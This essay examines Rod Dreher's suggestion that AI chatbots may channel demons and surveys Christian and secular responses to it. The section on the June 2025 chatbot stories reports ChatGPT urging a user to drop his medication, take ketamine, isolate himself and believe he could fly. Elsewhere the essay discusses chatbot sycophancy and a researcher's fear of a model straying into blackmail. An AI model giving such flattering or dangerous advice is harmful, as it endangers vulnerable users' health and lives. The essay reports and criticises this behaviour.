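Dreher brought up AI himself, near the end of his answer about 2054. He told Oppenheimer that the greatest danger to humanity is "the surrender of our humanity to technology, specifically to AI." He thought neither the left nor the right was prepared to resist it because, he said, most people belong to a cult of progress and hold the "idolatrous belief that we are our own gods."

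He then turned to the Holocaust. Germany, which he described as the most technologically and culturally advanced nation on earth, used its science for mass murder, and he thinks any people could do the same. The Bible teaches that humans bear the image of God, which gives them a dignity nobody may violate, but also that they are fallen and capable of terrible things. He asked what will stop the next Holocaust when most people have forgotten both teachings. He ended with the philosopher Martin Heidegger's remark that "only a god can save us", and asked what we do when the only god we obey is "the one in the mirror".

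In this passage, Dreher attributes the harm to humans rather than demons, and the false god is ourselves. He stops discussing AI almost at once and never says what surrendering to it would involve. It could mean falling in love with chatbots, letting them make decisions or giving them weapons, and each would need a different remedy. He also admits that the Germans had inherited Christianity and "still did it", so his proposed safeguard has already failed once. He could answer that losing Christianity would make matters worse. An atheist who believes in human dignity for other reasons could share his fear without accepting his explanation.

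When Dreher summarized the book for Oppenheimer, he put technology beside the occult, as he did with Brown. He did not mention demons in the passage on AI, perhaps because Oppenheimer had asked about the future of American society. He probably was not leaving them out to suit a liberal magazine, since he told Oppenheimer plainly in the same interview that he believed dark spirits had tormented him. He had also warned the National Catholic Register's readers about merging man with machine without saying that demons were behind it.

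The two warnings are compatible, since people could make an idol of a machine and a demon could take advantage of it, as early Christians believed had happened with statues. Dreher did not make that connection in Arc. He came closer after Robert Worth (2026), in *Rod Dreher's Demons*, a profile for The Atlantic, suggested that Dreher partly meant the demonic as a metaphor. Dreher replied that he absolutely believes in demons, but that even if AI is not a channel for them, we will come to treat it as "a kind of god, or demon." Ross Douthat's later interview for The New York Times also discussed the danger of granting technology godlike powers. That fear is easier to defend because it doesn't require spirits to exist, which also means the exorcists' testimony doesn't support it.

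### Who keeps him honest

When Oppenheimer asked who keeps him honest, Dreher objected to being called a spiritual leader and said he was at most a beggar showing other beggars where to find bread. He credited "neurotic self-doubt" more than humility. He said he had trusted organized conservatism, the Catholic Church and his family in Louisiana, that all three then fell apart, and that he expects more humiliations.

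The answer is disarming, but Dreher names nobody who checks his claims. He said his disappointments had taught him his own limits, though Oppenheimer had already listed some of them as signs that he keeps repeating himself. Self-doubt is also an unreliable check, because the person doubting decides when to stop.

Dreher also described his deliverance from depression to Deseret News. His research on exorcists had led him to believe that evil spirits can attach themselves to psychological wounds, so he asked his confessor, an exorcist, to cast out "a spirit of shame". He felt nothing during the prayers, but he took the relief that followed, which had lasted six weeks, as confirmation, and nobody involved was likely to look for another explanation.

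Dreher did tell Oppenheimer that mental illness rarely has a demonic origin, and relief from years of despair is worth having whatever caused it. But his own rule was to question such experiences at first, and the only hesitation he mentioned was about telling people something so personal.

Friends who don't believe in demons could ask Dreher the awkward questions, but he has lost some of those friends. In a later podcast episode, *The Notorious R.O.D*, Oppenheimer talked with the writer Damon Linker, an old friend of Dreher's who broke with him over what Linker considers his extremism, though the two have since been in touch more. Oppenheimer calls Dreher "reliably hysterical and apocalyptic" about the big picture, but also principled and unable to gloss over the sins of his own side. Worth, in a passage that Dreher reprinted, found him almost eager to have his views challenged.

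### Superstition, and the question nobody asked

Sympathetic people had doubts too. Dreher said on the Life & Faith episode *Living in Wonder with Rod Dreher* that his first publisher "didn't want the dark side in there", but he didn't say in the episode whether she doubted the stories or their appeal. Aaron Renn, a Protestant host who thinks Dreher is good at spotting the next big subject, bluntly asked on The Aaron Renn Show whether enchantment is just superstition and whether demons are real. The show's notes list these questions but not Dreher's answers.

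His replies elsewhere suggest what he might have said. He told Brown that he dislikes the word "enchantment" because it sounds tacky and makes people think of fairy dust or witches. On eX-skeptic he said that he had "seen the demonic at work" as a journalist and had no doubt that the spirit world was real.

Neither reply would resolve the worry about superstition. A Christian who believes in demons can still be superstitious by seeing one at work where there is none. Renn and Dreher could agree that demons exist but disagree about whether one had ever spoken through a chatbot.

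In the published questions and transcripts from late 2024, no interviewer asked Dreher how a language model works or what a spirit would have to do to speak through one. Pageau discussed AI with him but described the conversation only as "a great discussion". Demetri Kofinas, a financial analyst, spent two hours with him on an undated episode of Hidden Forces. The episode notes mention the knowability of God and how to confront evil, but not AI. The transcript is available only to subscribers, so Kofinas may have asked about these things.

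Oppenheimer had the best opportunity to question Dreher's evidence. Immediately after Dreher warned about AI, Oppenheimer asked about his most recent encounter with spirits or demons, but neither man connected the encounter to the warning.

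## Interviews and Christian replies from 2025 on

The Australian podcast Life & Faith began 2025 with an interview in which Dreher defended the frightening half of his book, saying of enchantment, "You can't only have the bright side." This is a fair point to make to Christians, who often accept stories of angels but are embarrassed by stories of demons from the same kinds of witnesses. However, it supports the existence of demons, not any claim about where they are. Life & Faith's notes mention "the budding religion of technology worship" and, as a separate topic, possibly malign spiritual forces in the world. People could worship a machine with no spirit involved, so Dreher would have to connect the two topics to give listeners a reason to fear a demon in a chatbot.

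He also talked with Elizabeth Oldfield on The Sacred, a podcast from the British think tank Theos. Theos' undated *Scandals, Faith Crises & the Spiritual Realm with Rod Dreher* lists a chapter called "The Unseen Battle" that lasts less than four minutes. The keywords include exorcism and spiritual warfare but not AI or technology. Dreher was bolder about AI in his newsletter, and other writers mostly responded to what he wrote there.

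### The chatbot stories of June 2025

On June 13, 2025, Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times on people who had lost touch with reality while talking to ChatGPT. Brown retold three of the cases in the Church Times a week later. A man named Torres, who had just been through a bad breakup, asked ChatGPT whether we live in a simulation, as in the film *The Matrix*. ChatGPT took up the idea and told him to stop taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine and see less of other people, and he did. It then told him he could fly from a high building if he truly believed it. When he began to doubt this, ChatGPT said it had lied and suggested he contact the media.

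The second case was a lonely mother of two small children who believed a spirit was talking to her through the chatbot. Less than three months later she faced a domestic assault charge, and her husband had left and filed for divorce. The third was a young man in Florida who was in despair over losing "Juliet", a ChatGPT persona he loved. Police shot him dead when he attacked them.

In his newsletter, Dreher responded to Hill's article with the comparison to C. S. Lewis's talking head. Brown doesn't share Dreher's conclusion but understands the temptation to draw it. Brown finds a "quality of malevolence" in Torres's story that makes it easy to imagine a personal being behind the chatbot's replies.

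These cases are much better evidence of harm than the story of the boy and the demon, because a reporter interviewed the people involved, but they are no better as evidence of demons. Torres raised the idea of a simulation and the program elaborated on it. When he raised a doubt, the program agreed with that too. Its confession that it had lied is no more reliable than the other chatbot's confession that it was a demon. A demon that had almost persuaded a man to jump off a building would also have no obvious reason to send him to a journalist.

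Brown ends with the Florida man's father, who used ChatGPT to write his son's obituary. The father said the obituary was beautiful and that it frightened him because it was "like it read my heart". But he had already talked to ChatGPT for some time about his son's death, so it could draw on what he had told it.

Brown then asks whether it matters if the demons are real. He thinks the question could help people who already believe the world is full of spirits, because it would remind them that some spirits lie. The mother of two, for example, had told Hill she was not crazy. A lecture on statistics would probably not have persuaded her, but she might have listened to someone who asked how she knew her visitor was friendly. The risk is that this approach concedes that the visitor is real, and a frightened person may hear only that.

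On June 25 RealClearReligion linked to a more mocking response, *Is AI Demonic?*. Its writer calls Dreher's idea "a new one" after the familiar worries about work and student cheating, though it was at least two years old by then, and responds "(phew)" to the news that the boy's demon was a nice one. The writer also makes Dreher sound surer than he was, reporting that he has argued that chatbots are a conduit to real demons. In his newsletter that month, Dreher wrote only that AI "might be" one, "at least in part". A nice demon would not reassure a Christian who believes in demons, because demons in that tradition often flatter people. Torres's chatbot was friendly to him while it was telling him to change his medication.

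### Demons and misplaced attention

The most careful reply came from First Things, a conservative religious magazine, which published *Demons and ChatGPT* within five days of Hill's report. The essay begins by denying that ChatGPT has a mind, a soul or intentions. It argues that ChatGPT completes patterns in human language, and that people are mistaken to imagine it as a faster version of themselves.

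The essayist then turns to Augustine's account of pagan diviners, who looked for messages in animal entrails and the flight of birds. Augustine thought these signs meant nothing. He believed that vices the diviners had not noticed in themselves led them to mistake coincidences for revelations, and that demons saw the mistake and encouraged it.

Minucius Felix thought that demons steered birds in flight, and the equivalent for a chatbot would be a demon that altered the words the program produced. On Augustine's account, a demon doesn't have to touch the bird, so it could leave the program alone and influence the person reading the screen. That avoids the awkward question of how a spirit interferes with software, and it also means that nobody could find the demon by examining the software.

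The essayist in First Things writes that it is impossible to say "in any given case" whether a demon is behind the AI. The essayist is sure only that people treat chatbots as spiritual intermediaries, and quotes Dreher's phrase about Ouija boards to describe this. The danger, in the essayist's view, is that people hand over their judgment to a program that has none, and that comes to seem intimate and authoritative because it adapts to them.

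The essayist keeps most of Dreher's warning. A reader should still not ask a chatbot for secret knowledge, and may still believe that demons take advantage of those who do. But the essayist drops the claim that made Dreher's version alarming, that a demon may be answering. The essay also improves on Dreher's 2024 complaint about scattered attention. It cites John Cassian, an early monastic writer who taught that steady attention is the first defense against temptation. Because the essayist worries about where people direct their attention, the objection also applies to a chatbot that absorbs them.

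The advice, milder than Kingsnorth's, is that Christians should watch themselves and treat AI as a tool with no special claim on their trust. That would allow them to use it for a spreadsheet, but the advice is hard to follow because the same program, in the same window, will also discuss whether the universe is a simulation.

The essayist writes that demons mirror us, flatter us and reinforce our bad habits, and that the algorithm "does something nearly identical." If so, the algorithm is enough to explain what happened to Torres without demons.

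The essayist also puts nearly all the responsibility on the user, concluding that the "only real threat" is our willingness to go along with the delusion that the machine is our friend or our superior. But Torres asked how to escape from a simulation, and in Brown's account the program, not Torres, brought up his pills. The company makes choices too. According to Roll to Disbelieve (2025), a blog by an ex-Christian who writes as Captain Cassidy, ChatGPT's makers made it less sycophantic in April 2025, and the young man in Florida believed they had killed the persona he loved. So engineers can make the program more or less flattering for everyone at once, and even an improvement can hurt someone who has come to depend on it.

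### Other Christian answers

Catholic Answers, an American organization that explains and defends Catholic teaching, says briefly that AI is not demonic. It describes AI as a physical process, like electricity, that people can use for good or evil. The writer then asks what demons might do with it. Dreher could accept all of this, since his comparison of AI to a Ouija board never required the machine itself to be a demon. The comparison with electricity is less useful for judging his worry, because a chatbot, unlike electricity, can generate messages telling a user that he can fly.

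A writer for Seen & Unseen, a Christian magazine, starts from Augustine's *City of God*, which describes pagan religion as a vast demonic deception that worked through false miracles, dreams and theater. The writer argues that chatbots also work by illusion, since they can produce a confident-sounding essay full of falsehoods, or companionship that ends in self-harm. The effects are similar, but Augustine's demons meant to deceive, while a language model can produce a false sentence the same way it produces a true one, without any intent.

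The writer concludes, with suitable modesty, that the illusions are "not necessarily demonic in themselves" and that the test is whether they lead people toward truth or trap them in deception. The writer recommends fasting from chatbots and patiently verifying what they produce. An atheist could follow the same advice, and checking the facts would do Christians good whether or not demons caused the errors.

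Captain Cassidy had noticed users of the companion app Replika saying since about 2020 that demons could inhabit it, well before Dreher wrote about the boy. She also found a 2023 poll on an Orthodox Christian forum in which more people thought AI could be possessed than thought it couldn't. Anyone on the forum could vote, so the poll doesn't show what Orthodox Christians in general believe. One Christian blogger she quotes thinks it is a "category mistake" to call AI an actual demon. But he is surer than Dreher that AI involves spiritual powers, and says he is "almost certainly" interacting with them when he uses it.

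In Roll to Disbelieve, Cassidy also recalls working at a virtual reality game in a shopping mall in 1993 and 1994, where evangelicals regularly lectured her that it was demonic. She concludes that they need a villain and will find one in any new machine. Dreher's book lists virtual reality among the false routes to enchantment, so he might say that the evangelicals at the mall saw the danger early. Still, someone who remembers those warnings has reason to ask for more evidence for the ones about AI.

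Kingsnorth brought a harsher version of the idea to evangelicals in October 2025, when Russell Moore interviewed him for Christianity Today about his book *Against the Machine*. The notes for The Russell Moore Show describe AI "not as invention, but as invocation", and say that this sounds insane until you realize that the people who build these systems don't fully understand them. It's true that they don't, but doctors don't fully understand anesthesia either. Kingsnorth also reached a secular audience, so people could by then have picked up the idea without having heard of Dreher. In The New York Times' *This Is the War Against Human Nature*, he told the columnist Ross Douthat that there was "something very spiritually dark about the internet".

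### Dreher's position in 2026

Robert Worth spent five days with Dreher in France in the summer of 2025, around the start of a pilgrimage to Chartres, where Dreher had first felt certain of God. In his profile for the March 2026 issue of The Atlantic, Worth writes that Dreher often speaks of AI "as a portal to the demonic" and that the warnings about demons in phones and laptops seem to appeal to young people in France. The pilgrims are not typical of young French people, but their interest shows that the warnings have reached people other than American conservatives.

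Worth, a liberal who is not religious, suspected that the demonic was partly a metaphor for Dreher, a way of talking about the psychic disturbances of the age. Damon Linker responded to the profile in a similar spirit in *Rod Dreher's Exile* (2026), which singles out Worth's remark that Dreher gives a full portrait of our "cultural despair" and calls it exactly right. Both men can learn from Dreher in this way without believing in demons.

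Dreher reprinted long passages of the profile in his newsletter. He answered "All true" to the one that includes the line about the portal. He wrote that he had first thought Worth's suggestion about metaphor was wrong, but found it "plausible" on a second reading. He said AI "could be — could be" a vector for literal demons. He was no more certain than in June 2025, when he had hedged in much the same way. But he now said openly that part of his warning would hold even if there were no demons, because people would come to treat AI like a god or a demon anyway.

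In the same newsletter, Dreher quoted a New Yorker article about Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. The article contains a good explanation of how a chatbot could come to call itself a demon, although Dreher did not use it that way. In it, a researcher named Lindsey compares the model to an author and the helpful Assistant to a character the author writes. Lindsey wants the author to write only about that character, rather than get bored and decide that the story would be better with "a bit of blackmail". A model that strays from the Assistant character in this way might well play a disembodied spirit when a boy asks if it is one.

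Lindsey also told the magazine that he saw nothing mystical in the models, though he found their growing self-awareness surprising. Dreher's own comment was about the people who build the models, and it raised a worry that doesn't require belief in spirits. He agreed with the article that researchers are making these systems because they can, and said that nothing would stop them, even if the result is bad for us. He thought "because we can" might one day be civilization's famous last words.

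Dreher returned to the human side of the danger in an interview on *Interesting Times with Ross Douthat*, a New York Times podcast that began in 2025. The interview probably ran in the summer of 2026, because the show released no Dreher episode between January 22 and May 21 of that year, and The New York Times lists August 13 as Douthat's last episode as host. An earlier date is possible, but the main subject was "Weimar America", the theme of a book that Dreher was still describing as his next one early in the year.

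In his respectful introduction for The New York Times, Douthat calls doom the consistent theme of Dreher's work but advises listeners not to dismiss him, because "he's been right before." Dreher told him that American totalitarianism might not resemble Hitler's or Stalin's and could be "something all American". The introduction also mentions the dangers ahead "when we grant godlike powers to our technology", but it doesn't mention demons. Granting a machine godlike powers is different from worshipping it, which is what Dreher had feared in his newsletter. A government could let software decide who gets a loan or who goes to prison without anyone revering the software, and prayer and discernment would do little to remedy that.
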